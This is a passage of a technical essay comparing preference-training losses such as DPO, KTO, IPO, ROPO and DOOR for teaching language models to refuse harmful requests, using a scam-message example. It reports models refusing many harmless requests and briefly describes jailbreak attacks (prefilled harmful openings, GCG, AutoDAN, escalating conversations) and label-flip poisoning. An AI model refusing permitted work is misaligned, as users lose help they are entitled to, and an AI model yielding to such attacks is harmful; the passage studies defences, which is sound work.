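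KTO trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs, although developers can split each pair into two training examples. Apart from constants, its loss for one response is −σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid function, whose derivative is a bell-shaped curve. KTO also uses z, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. For a desirable response, u is positive only if the response's log-probability has risen by more than z.

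Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proved that a response's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as u becomes very large or very negative, if the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They consider this useful when labels are noisy, because a desirable response with a very negative u may be mislabelled. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn, so they suggest lowering β and making more passes through the data.

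Each response has its own u, so a large change in one response's log-probability does not reduce the other's weight. Suppose the scam message's log-probability falls by 40 nats, the refusal's does not change, and z is zero. At β = 0.1, the bell-shaped part of the weight falls to 0.018 for the scam message but stays at its peak of 0.25 for the refusal. Under DPO, the two responses share one weight, which falls to 0.018.

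### What counts as a hard pair

Unlike a hard image, a pair can be hard in DPO even when the model gets it right, because the margin subtracts the reference model's own preference between the two responses. Suppose a model already refuses one harmful request 99% of the time and complies with another 99% of the time. The pairs for both requests start with a margin of zero, so DPO initially gives them the same weight of 0.5, even though the model handles only the first request well.

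As training proceeds, a pair stays hard if its margin has grown little or has fallen, even if the model has ranked it correctly all along. A pair can also become easy while the model still ranks it wrongly. Meng and colleagues measured this on UltraFeedback, a large set of general chat preferences. After DPO training, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs with a positive DPO margin.

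IPO has the same limitation, even when training succeeds perfectly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target for the log-probability gap between the two responses is the reference model's gap plus a constant. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 12 nats and the constant is 10, the loss reaches zero while the trained model still favours the rejected response by 2 nats.

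Ou and Zhang attributed mean absolute error's failure on 100 classes to tiny initial weights. Preference training with a reference model avoids such small weights because every pair starts at zero, where the same bell-shaped weight peaks. KTO also starts at its peak, since each response's log-probability is unchanged and z is zero.

The starting point also changes how a bell-shaped weight affects mislabelled examples. Correctly labelled images first gain weight as the model learns them, but correctly labelled pairs start at the top of the bell, so learning reduces their weight from the first step. A mislabelled pair whose margin has fallen to −2 and a correctly labelled pair whose margin has risen to 2 both have a weight of 0.10. Under DPO, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12 respectively. The bell-shaped weight therefore removes DPO's emphasis on the mislabelled pair, but it does not give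 the correct pair more weight than the mislabelled one.

### Starting weights without a reference model

Without a reference model, margins can start far from zero, and the difference in length between a refusal and a harmful answer makes this likely. If the 20-token refusal has a log-probability of −15 and the 200-token scam message has −200, CPO with β = 0.1 starts with a margin of 0.1 × 185 = 18.5. The gradient weight σ(−18.5) is about one hundred-millionth, so the pair is saturated before training begins. CPO's SFT term still raises the probability of the refusal, but the loss does essentially nothing to make the scam message less probable. With the original SLiC, the pair also starts out saturated for any target δ below 185 nats.

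Any weight that vanishes at large margins is therefore tiny at the start of training, because the pair is already too easy. Ou and Zhang's experiments had the same problem for the opposite reason, since the images started out too hard for a bell-shaped weight.

The imbalance reverses for pairs meant to prevent over-refusal. If the chosen response is a helpful 200-token answer to a harmless request and the rejected one is a 20-token refusal, with the same log-probabilities as before, the starting margin is −18.5. The σ term is then very close to 1, and a bell-shaped weight would be close to zero. On a dataset that mixes both kinds of pair, the pairwise part of CPO would push the model strongly towards long answers and very little towards refusals. This problem is less likely to arise in machine translation, for which Xu and colleagues developed CPO, because two candidate translations of a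 sentence usually have similar lengths.

Meng and colleagues found a similar effect in general chat training. When they removed the division by length from SimPO, the model learned poorly from pairs in which the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, and it produced long, repetitive text. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate of a model built on Mistral-7B fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. They explain that a loss on total log-probabilities forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the chosen response is longer. The weights fit this explanation, since pairs with a longer chosen response start with negative margins and large weights.

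Dividing by length largely solves the problem for SimPO. The refusal averages −0.75 nats per token and the scam message −1. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the starting margin is 0.5, and the σ term is σ(1 − 0.5) = 0.62, close to DPO's starting value. A reference-free loss can still start with a small weight if the two responses differ greatly in average log-probability. This might happen with a bell-shaped loss if people wrote the refusals in wording to which the model assigns low probability. SimPO at these settings instead gives a pair more weight when the refusal is less probable per token than the harmful answer.

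Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a bell-shaped loss of this kind by running KTO without a reference model. They compared each response's log-probability with the model's entropy, or average uncertainty, which puts responses typical of the model near the peak of the curve. A 7-billion-parameter chat model trained this way scored 47.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 51.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With standard KTO, it scored 53.5 and 52.6. The version without a reference model worked only with a weight of 1.75 on desirable responses; weights of 1.5 and 2.0 lowered scores by several points. A bell-shaped weight can therefore work without a reference model, provided something else places the examples near its centre.

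### Why easy pairs still lose their weight

A bell-shaped weight does not prevent saturation. When the margin m is large, σ(m) is close to 1, so DPO's weight σ(−m) and the mean-absolute-error weight σ(m)σ(−m) both shrink like e^(−m). At a margin of 4, both are about 0.018.

The bell-shaped weight falls more slowly than DPO's at first because it is flat at its peak. At a margin of 1, it retains 79% of its starting weight, against 54% for DPO. With both weights scaled to start at the same value, the bell-shaped weight is 2σ(m) times DPO's, which is always less than double. On easy pairs, where DPO's weight shrinks like e^(−m), doubling it delays saturation by only log 2, or about 0.7 units of margin. At β = 0.1, that is 7 nats, or 0.035 nats per token of the scam message. The Savage loss saturates sooner because its weight shrinks like e^(−2m).

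A lower β postpones saturation much further by stretching the curve. At β = 0.01, the scam message would have to lose 400 nats instead of 40 before DPO's weight fell to 0.018. But β also controls how close the trained model stays to the reference model. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with each loss over a range of β values and judged the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With DPO, the model trained at β = 0.01 drifted far from the reference model and its summaries got worse, while the model trained at β = 100 stayed too close to improve much.

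Tang and colleagues also worked out how β should differ between losses. Near the start of training, the strength of the pull towards the reference model depends on β × |f″(0)/f′(0)|. That ratio is the fraction of its starting weight that a pair loses per unit of margin. It is 1 for IPO and 0.5 for DPO, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same initial pull. In the experiments, the squared losses did best at a β of around 1, and most of the others at around 10. With a suitable β for each loss, the best results were similar. In a second comparison, with a different AI judge, the choice of β also mattered more than the choice of loss. These were summarisation tasks, in which the two responses are far more alike than a refusal and a scam message.

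SimPO delays saturation by dividing log-probabilities by length and adding a target margin. With β = 2, γ = 1 and the refusal's log-probability unchanged, SimPO's σ term falls to 0.018 only when the scam message's log-probability has dropped by 2.25 nats per token, or 450 nats in total. DPO at β = 0.1 reaches the same value after a drop of 0.2 nats per token.

In Meng and colleagues' chat experiments, removing the target margin by setting γ to zero lowered the adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a model trained from a base version of Mistral-7B, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for one trained from the instruction-tuned version. As γ increased, the model ordered a growing share of held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Higher targets also lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses. Keeping pairs in the update for longer can therefore widen the margin without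 improving the model's own answers.

The unhinged loss, which did well in image classification, avoids saturation altogether, but language models have responded badly to constant weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues changed KTO's weighting curve while keeping the rest of the method:

| Weighting curve for each response | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped (standard KTO) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
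| DPO-shaped, σ(−u) | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Constant | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Performance on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed with a constant weight. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues saw text degenerate when they removed the weight from DPO. An undesirable response's log-probability has no lower limit, so a constant weight keeps pushing it down throughout training.

The gap between the bell-shaped and DPO-shaped curves is harder to interpret. The starting weights are 0.25 for the bell, 0.5 for the DPO shape and 1 for the constant, so at a fixed learning rate the DPO-shaped and constant curves also produce larger initial updates than the bell. Tang and colleagues tuned β for each loss and found little difference between curves, but all but one of their losses were convex, and none was the mean-absolute-error loss that produces the bell.

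## The view that ambiguous and mislabelled pairs get too much weight

Suppose an annotator mistakenly swaps the labels on the PIN pair, so that the scam message becomes the chosen response and the refusal the rejected one. The rest of the dataset still teaches the model to refuse such requests, so the refusal becomes more likely and the scam message less likely. The flipped pair's margin, m, therefore falls, and its weight under DPO, σ(−m), rises.

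At a margin of −4, a mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.98, while a correctly labelled pair at a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.018. If 10% of the labels are wrong and training has reached these margins, the mislabelled pairs have about six times the total weight of the correctly labelled ones. With 2% wrong, the two groups have roughly equal weight. Liang and colleagues, who developed robust preference optimization (ROPO), argue that DPO can amplify label errors this way, because the model's ranking may be correct when it conflicts with the label.

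They also worked out what DPO would learn from unlimited noisy data. If raters prefer a response with probability P, and random errors flip a fraction ε of the labels, the best-fitting model predicts a preference probability of

P + (1 − 2P) × ε

If 95% of raters would prefer a refusal, flipping 40% of the labels lowers the predicted preference to 59% and DPO's target margin from 2.9 to 0.4. Longer training can worsen the damage. After Liang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a summarisation dataset, Llama-2-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 42.4% of the time after one pass of DPO and 39.2% after three.

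A similar concern is that ambiguous pairs get too much weight. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give the example of two sensible tips for relieving stress, hiking at weekends and stretching at work. The label on such a pair gives little information about what people want, but the pair's margin tends to stay near zero, where DPO's weight is about 0.5. Clear pairs lose weight as the model learns them, so ambiguous pairs make up a growing share of the update. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that plain DPO does worse on pairs with small quality gaps, but argues that they are useful when trained differently.

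### cDPO and rDPO shift the weight in opposite directions

Two early remedies, conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO), both use an estimate of the flip rate ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced rDPO and credited cDPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its margin, so the loss for the swapped pair is L(−m). The two methods combine these losses as follows:

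cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × L(m) + ε × L(−m)

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, a technique known as label smoothing. rDPO subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, provided that ε is the true flip rate.

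Differentiating with respect to m gives the weights:

cDPO weight = σ(−m) − ε

rDPO weight = σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

cDPO shifts DPO's weight curve down and rDPO shifts it up, without changing its shape. With ε = 0.1, cDPO's weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and then turns negative, so the loss has a target margin, as IPO does. rDPO's weight never falls below 0.125 at the same ε.

rDPO therefore pushes harder on every pair, including the flipped ones, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that its updates on those are more aggressive in the wrong direction. It still helps on average because correct pairs outnumber flipped ones and no longer drop out of the update. This is the same route to robustness as the unhinged loss takes in image classification. It needs more data, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 25 at a flip rate of 40%.

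Later papers confuse the two methods. Sun and colleagues give cDPO's formula, with the plus sign, under the name rDPO and compare it to label smoothing, so it is unclear which loss produced their rDPO results. Liang and colleagues also describe both methods as label smoothing. They say cDPO tolerates noise only at ε = 0.5, where its weight is zero at the start of training, so the model would learn nothing.

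In the original rDPO experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. The rDPO model's reviews averaged 0.99 on a sentiment classifier, the same as for DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO averaged 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

Other researchers got mixed results. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate of 40%, and it did no better than DPO on either of two chat datasets. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, flipped 40% of the labels in a summarisation dataset and compared each method's summaries with DPO's. rDPO won 52% of the comparisons and lost 11%, with the rest tied, while cDPO won 11% and lost 26%.

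### How ROPO reduces the weight of hard pairs

ROPO changes the shape of the curve by adding a multiple of mean absolute error to the DPO loss. With p = σ(m), and leaving out a constant that rescales the whole loss,

ROPO loss = −log p + α(1 − p)

Its weight is that of cross-entropy, 1 − p, plus α times that of mean absolute error, p(1 − p):

ROPO weight = (1 − p)(1 + αp)

This is symmetric cross-entropy applied to pairs, with mean absolute error making up α/(1 + α) of the mixture. Liang and colleagues used α = 14 in their main experiments, or 93% mean absolute error. The table compares the curves, with each weight divided by the same loss's weight at m = 0. The last row is the sigmoid loss, which is mean absolute error alone.

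| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| cDPO (ε = 0.1) | 2.21 | 1.95 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| rDPO (ε = 0.1) | 1.77 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| ROPO (α = 14) | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Under DPO, a flipped pair at a margin of −4 has 55 times the weight of a correct pair at 4. The ratio is about 8 for rDPO, 5 for ROPO and 1 for the sigmoid loss. A hard pair always keeps some weight under ROPO, because the weight levels off at about a quarter of its peak as the margin falls. Liang and colleagues kept some of the DPO loss in ROPO because the sigmoid loss alone pushes the predicted preference towards certainty even when raters are almost evenly split, and they worried that this would override minority views.

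Partway through training, the full method also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replaces them with new pairs, built by sampling new responses from the model to the same prompts. Tests of the full method therefore reveal little about the effect of the weighting curve, but one ablation isolates it. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won.

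| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the loss alone recovered 3.6 of the 7.9 points that DPO lost, and filtering recovered another 1.8. With no added flips, the loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO. That comparison is less reliable because the DPO figure comes from a published model, Zephyr-7B-β, rather than the team's own training run. Still, the results are consistent with the curves in that reducing the weight of hard pairs helps when many of them are mislabelled and may hurt performance slightly when few are.

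### Why a symmetric loss can still improve the model

Nishimori and colleagues dropped the DPO term. Their method, symmetric preference optimization (SymPO), uses symmetric losses, for which a pair's loss and its loss with the labels swapped add up to a constant. As in image classification, randomly flipping fewer than half the labels then leaves the best possible model unchanged, and the developer does not need to know ε.

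A symmetric loss cannot recover how strongly people prefer one response to another, but Nishimori and colleagues proved that the order of preference is enough to raise the average true reward above the reference model's. The model that minimises the loss gives a higher implicit reward to whichever response most raters prefer. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with this reward, so better responses gain probability at the expense of worse ones.

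This guarantee is weak for refusal, because a model can improve on average and still comply with most harmful requests. The proof also assumes unlimited data covering every possible pair of responses. A safety dataset may contain one refusal and one scam message for the PIN request, but no rewordings of the scam. The proof further assumes that errors do not depend on the pair, though Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones.

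The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, trained on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dialogues. GPT-4o-mini then compared each answer's helpfulness with a reference answer's. The table gives win rates in percent for the main losses, including ROPO's loss without ROPO's filtering or new pairs. The ramp loss is another symmetric loss, made of straight-line segments.

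| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss had the highest win rate on both datasets when 40% of the labels were flipped, but more than half of its lead over DPO was already there without added flips. Errors in the original labels could explain that part of the lead, and so could the use of β = 0.1 for all the methods. By Tang and colleagues' measure, the same β pulls a model towards its reference less strongly under the sigmoid loss than under DPO at the start of training, because the sigmoid loss's weight is flat at a margin of zero.

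### Weights and targets that adapt during training

The methods described so far fix a weighting curve in advance. Qu and colleagues instead trained a small network to set each pair's weight from the implicit rewards of its two responses. They had no clean labels to train it on, so they translated prompts from English to Chinese and back. They then trained the network to choose weights that led the language model to rank the two responses the same way for both versions of the prompt.

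On summaries with 20% of pairs flipped, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On the HH dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. The resulting model still beat DPO in 41% of comparisons and lost about 17%, so identifying flipped pairs cannot explain much of that gain.

Qu and colleagues also tried a fixed weight of σ(m) on the DPO loss. If training treats this weight as a constant at each step, the gradient weight becomes σ(m)σ(−m), the same bell-shaped curve as in the sigmoid loss. On summaries with 30% of labels flipped, the fixed weight won 61.5% of comparisons with DPO, about the same as the learned weights' 61.1%. On HH dialogues with 30% flipped, the learned weights did clearly better, winning 74.0% compared with 63.9% for the fixed weight.

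Sun and colleagues adjust SimPO's target margin for each pair. Pairs with a wide reward gap get a higher target, so they contribute to the update for longer, while ambiguous pairs get a lower target and therefore less weight. On two chat benchmarks, this raised Mistral-7B's average score from 26.9 to 29.0 with no added label flips, and from 23.1 to 24.7 with 20% flips. The flips lowered the score by 4.3 points with adjusted targets and by 3.8 points with ordinary SimPO, so the adjustment did not make the model more robust to flipped labels in this test.

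Other methods correct suspect labels or remove risky pairs. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin during training to classify each pair as clean, flipped or tied. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, this method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) deals with an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Its method finds the pairs whose flips would change the gradient most, and either removes them or reduces their weight.

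### How often safety labels are wrong

Citing earlier studies, Liang and colleagues put the noise in preference data at 20–40%, for both human and AI annotators. These figures cover preference data in general and include ambiguous choices as well as plain errors. *RE-PO* attributes the noise to annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or malicious feedback. Chowdhury and colleagues got their best results on the HH dialogues with ε = 0.1, but they chose that value by tuning and did not measure the error rate.

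Disagreements over safety labels often reflect different policies. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a large safety dataset, with judgements under a stricter policy. Most of the disagreements involved borderline responses that presented potentially harmful facts neutrally, and *CourtGuard* describes these disagreements as systematic and "not random noise". If annotators consistently accept such responses, a model trained with a robust loss will still learn their rule.

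Clear refusal pairs are probably mislabelled much less often than borderline ones. An annotator may struggle to rank two cautious answers about tax avoidance, but is unlikely to mistake a ready-to-send scam for a refusal. Experiments that flip 40% of labels at random therefore probably exaggerate the problem for clear pairs and miss the consistent errors that affect borderline pairs.

### When a correct refusal pair looks mislabelled

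The tests by Chowdhury, Liang, Nishimori, Qu, Sun and their colleagues measured sentiment, helpfulness or general answer quality, not how often a model refuses harmful requests. Some of the HH dialogues contain harmful requests, but a judge who scores only helpfulness could count a proper refusal as a loss. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) comes closer because it flips up to 40% of the labels in safety training. DPO degraded markedly as the flip rate rose, but the paper measured this by win rate on clean validation data, not by refusal rate.

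This gap matters because a correct refusal pair can have the same margin as a flipped one. Suppose other training data makes the model better at writing persuasive messages, and the scam message gains 40 nats while the refusal stays where it was. The correctly labelled PIN pair now has a margin of −4. DPO gives it a weight of 0.98, so training strongly counteracts the change. The sigmoid loss gives it a weight of 0.02, so the pair has almost no influence even though the model has become more likely to comply.

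ROPO's loss keeps 31% of the pair's starting weight, but its filter may remove the pair. Liang and colleagues build replacement pairs because filtering can discard important prompts. The method tries each original response as the chosen one, with a newly sampled response as the rejected one, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. Here the replacement would make things worse, because the scam message has gained more probability than the refusal and would therefore be the chosen response in the lowest-loss pair.

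Methods that correct labels carry a similar risk, since mistaking this pair for a flipped one would train the model to comply. Cho and colleagues checked for such self-confirming errors and report that their method was stable. Trimming pairs with a large potential impact could instead make clear refusal pairs among the first to be removed. Flipping a label changes the multiplier on the update direction from σ(−m) to −σ(m), a change of exactly 1 at any margin, so the impact depends only on the size of the update direction. That size may well be large for a short refusal paired with a long scam message, because the two have little text in common.

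Defenders of bell-shaped weights have a good partial reply. When the loss uses a reference model, every pair starts at a margin of zero, where the weight is at or near its peak, even if the model has always complied with that request. A correct refusal pair loses weight only if training moves the model the wrong way on it. Training on other refusal pairs may then raise its margin again and restore its weight. This recovery is less likely for rare kinds of harmful request. The reply also does not cover losses without a reference model, where a pair can start with a strongly negative margin.

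Whether hard pairs deserve less weight also depends on how many of them are mislabelled. If fewer than half are, and the correct and mislabelled pairs produce updates of similar size that affect the same behaviour, the net update is in the right direction and a larger weight helps. Liang and colleagues looked at the 20% of pairs with the highest loss in a summarisation dataset with some labels flipped. Under DPO, about 34% of those pairs were flipped, so discarding them would have removed roughly two correct pairs for each wrong one. Under ROPO, the share was 60%, which makes filtering more defensible, although 40% of the discarded pairs would still be correct.

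The margin alone cannot show which pairs are mislabelled, so developers need other evidence. In the safety experiment with flipped labels, the version that used an external reward model did best at every flip rate, because its signal did not depend on the corrupted labels. A simpler check may be enough for clear refusal pairs. Before training, a person or a classifier can confirm that the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies.

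## The view that clear refusal pairs lose their weight too soon

A small weight can protect a model from a wrong label, but if the label is right, it makes sense only once the model has learned what the pair teaches. Zhao and colleagues argue that in safety training, DPO often reduces the weight on clear refusal pairs before then. Once training has raised the refusal's probability far enough relative to the harmful answer's, the pair's weight falls towards zero. DPO then largely stops making the refusal more probable, even if the model still rarely refuses.

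### How quickly the weight falls

The argument assumes that the model writes each response as a single token. Such a model works like an image classifier, with a score for every possible response. The softmax function divides by the same total for both responses in a pair, so that total cancels when DPO compares them, and the margin is

m = β × (change in the refusal's score − change in the harmful answer's score)

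If the refusal's score has risen by at least C more than the harmful answer's, the margin is at least βC, and therefore

weight = σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m) ≤ 1/(1 + e^(βC)) < e^(−βC)

The weight shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.5, so a gap of 8 nats reduces the weight to about e^(−4), or 0.018.

Real responses have many tokens, and each token has its own softmax total, which depends on the text before it. These totals no longer cancel once the two responses diverge. The bound still holds if C measures the gap between the two responses' changes in total log-probability, but the same gap is then much weaker evidence about behaviour.

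In the single-token model, a gap of 8 nats multiplies the odds of refusing rather than complying by nearly 3,000. If those were the model's only two options and it had refused 1% of the time, it would now refuse about 97% of the time, so the slowdown in training would hardly matter. Spread over the 200-token scam message, 8 nats is only 0.04 nats per token, so each token keeps about 96% of its former probability. The single-token assumption therefore understates the problem. Saturation does the most harm when the harmful answer is long, because tiny changes to its tokens add up to a wide gap.

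### A loss that trains the two responses separately

Zhao and colleagues propose a loss called dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), which drops the comparison between the two responses. It has one term for each:

DOOR loss = −log π(refusal) − (2/β) × log σ(−βd)

Here d is the change in the harmful answer's log-probability relative to the reference model.

The refusal term is ordinary cross-entropy, but each training example places the first few tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, as if the model had already started to comply. For the PIN request, the example would begin with the opening words of the scam message, and the model would learn to continue with "I can't help with tricking her into giving up her PIN." The length of the opening varies at random. This prepares the model for a common kind of attack, in which the attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer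 and relies on the model to continue it.

The other term is negative preference optimization (NPO), a method developed to make models unlearn unwanted text. It lowers the probability of the harmful answer with a weight of 2σ(βd). (Zhao and colleagues' gradient formula omits the 2.) The weight starts at 1, never exceeds 2, and falls towards zero as the harmful answer becomes less probable. NPO saturates much as DPO does, but unlike in DPO, a fall in the harmful answer's probability doesn't reduce the weight on the refusal.

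The table shows this for the PIN pair at β = 0.5, assuming the refusal's log-probability stays the same. Each weight should be compared with the top value in its own column, because the two losses are on different scales.

| Change in the scam message (nats) | DPO, both responses | DOOR, refusal | DOOR, scam message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| −8 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.036 |
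| −16 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.0007 |

### Why the "constant" weight still fades

Zhao and colleagues say that the refusal's effective learning rate under DOOR is always 1, and that this gives a constant and sustained increase in its probability. But the 1 is only the coefficient on the gradient of log π(refusal), and that gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. In the single-token model, the cross-entropy gradient on the refusal's score has size 1 − p, where p is the refusal's probability, just as in image classification. In a longer refusal, the same rule applies to each token.

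DPO therefore slows down when the gap between the responses is wide, even if the refusal is still improbable, while cross-entropy slows down only when the refusal itself is probable. The 20-token refusal with a log-probability of −15 has an average token probability of about 47%, so cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of its tokens no matter how improbable the scam message becomes. If the model already writes a particular refusal almost every time, cross-entropy has little effect from the start, whereas DPO still begins with a weight of 0.5.

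The refusals in DOOR's training data came from the original aligned model, which probably already gave them a high probability. The same refusal is much less likely after the opening of a harmful answer, so cross-entropy training can still raise its probability substantially. This may explain why the partly harmful openings matter so much in DOOR.

### What happened in Llama-3-8B

Zhao and colleagues tested these losses on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which already refused many harmful requests. The training data had about 400 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 400 ordinary instructions. The safety loss made up 20% of the total, and cross-entropy on helpful answers to the ordinary instructions made up the rest. Training ran for ten passes.

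The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B and the share of harmless requests it refused. GCG and AutoDAN automatically generate text and add it to a harmful request. In the escalating conversations, a user starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards a harmful goal. SFT here means training with cross-entropy on refusals, including refusals after partly harmful openings, without the NPO term.

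| Training | Attacker supplies start of answer | GCG | AutoDAN | Escalating conversation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |

When the attacker supplied the start of the answer, DPO left the model about three times as vulnerable as SFT did. The DPO model's results on this attack also looked more like those of a model trained with NPO alone, which learns nothing from refusals. Both findings fit the claim that DPO mainly suppresses harmful text.

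However, the training data may explain some of the gap between SFT and DPO in the table, though probably not all of it. The SFT model trained on partly harmful openings, but the published results don't show whether the DPO model did too. In a separate test, these openings also helped DPO, but less than they helped SFT.

The GCG and AutoDAN results support the saturation argument less well. DPO and SFT were about equal on both, even though SFT's training on refusals does not depend on the margin. DOOR, which combines refusal training with NPO, cut attack success by four or five points more than either, and a version that weights individual tokens did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues optimised these attacks against the original model and reused them on the trained ones, which made them easier to resist.

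None of the three losses helped much against escalating conversations. There were only 94 of these for Llama-3-8B, and the attack succeeded in 49 with DPO, 48 with SFT and 46 with DOOR.

After a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave refusals a lower probability than the original model did. This points to a cause other than saturation, because a vanishing weight would stop the probability from rising but would not push it down. DPO can also fail to teach refusal without saturating. The Brazilian-Portuguese model that Menezes and colleagues trained refused none of the held-out requests, even though its gradient weights were still at about half their starting value.

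### The complaint that DPO never stops

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already criticised DPO for almost the opposite reason. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), they argued that DPO overfits when one of two responses is always preferred, and they proposed IPO as the solution.

The argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model. If raters prefer the refusal every time, σ of the difference in reward must equal 1, which requires an infinite difference. The best model under DPO then gives the scam message a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which β is supposed to control, has no effect on the result of training.

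This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of raters would prefer one response but the dataset contains only one or two ratings, all of them may agree. Language-model datasets contain widely varied responses and usually rate each pair only once, so most preferences look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback is less affected because its separate reward model tends to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the penalty counterbalance them.

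They illustrated the difference with two responses that the reference model considers equally likely, one of which is always preferred. DPO eventually gives the preferred response a probability of 1. IPO gives it a probability of σ(0.5/τ), where τ is the constant that sets the strength of the penalty. That probability is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. The developer can therefore choose how far the model moves by setting τ.

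### How both complaints can be right

Zhao and colleagues describe how quickly DPO learns, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the result it would approach with unlimited training. DPO's weight never reaches zero, so if the labels always agree and nothing else interferes, the margin keeps growing forever, more and more slowly. Under plain gradient descent, with an update direction of constant size, the time to reach a margin of m is proportional to m + e^m − 1. Reaching a margin of 8 therefore takes about 52 times as long as reaching a margin of 4.

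The two complaints also apply to different responses. A refusal's log-probability cannot rise above zero, so if the margin grows without limit, nearly all of that growth must eventually come from lowering the harmful answer's log-probability. DPO can train too little on the refusal and still train too much against the harmful answer, because the same weight scales both updates.

Both teams used versions of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. If all the gradients shrink together, this rescaling largely cancels the shrinkage, and the model keeps changing. A saturated pair therefore loses influence mainly relative to other training data whose gradients are still large, such as the ordinary instructions in Zhao and colleagues' mixture.

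Their Gemma-2-2B results suggest that DPO kept changing the model after the first pass through the data, when most of the gain in safety came. In later passes, general ability declined more with DPO than with the SFT-based methods.

IPO would limit this kind of overtraining, but it doesn't ensure that the model refuses, because its weight reaches zero at the target gap whether or not the refusal is probable by then. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compared IPO with DPO on models from eight families, which they first fine-tuned on general instructions and then trained on a safety preference dataset. IPO kept over-refusal low and answers helpful, but it made the models only slightly safer. DPO made them much safer, but with more over-refusal and worse answers. Both methods used their published default settings, so a different target might have made IPO more effective.

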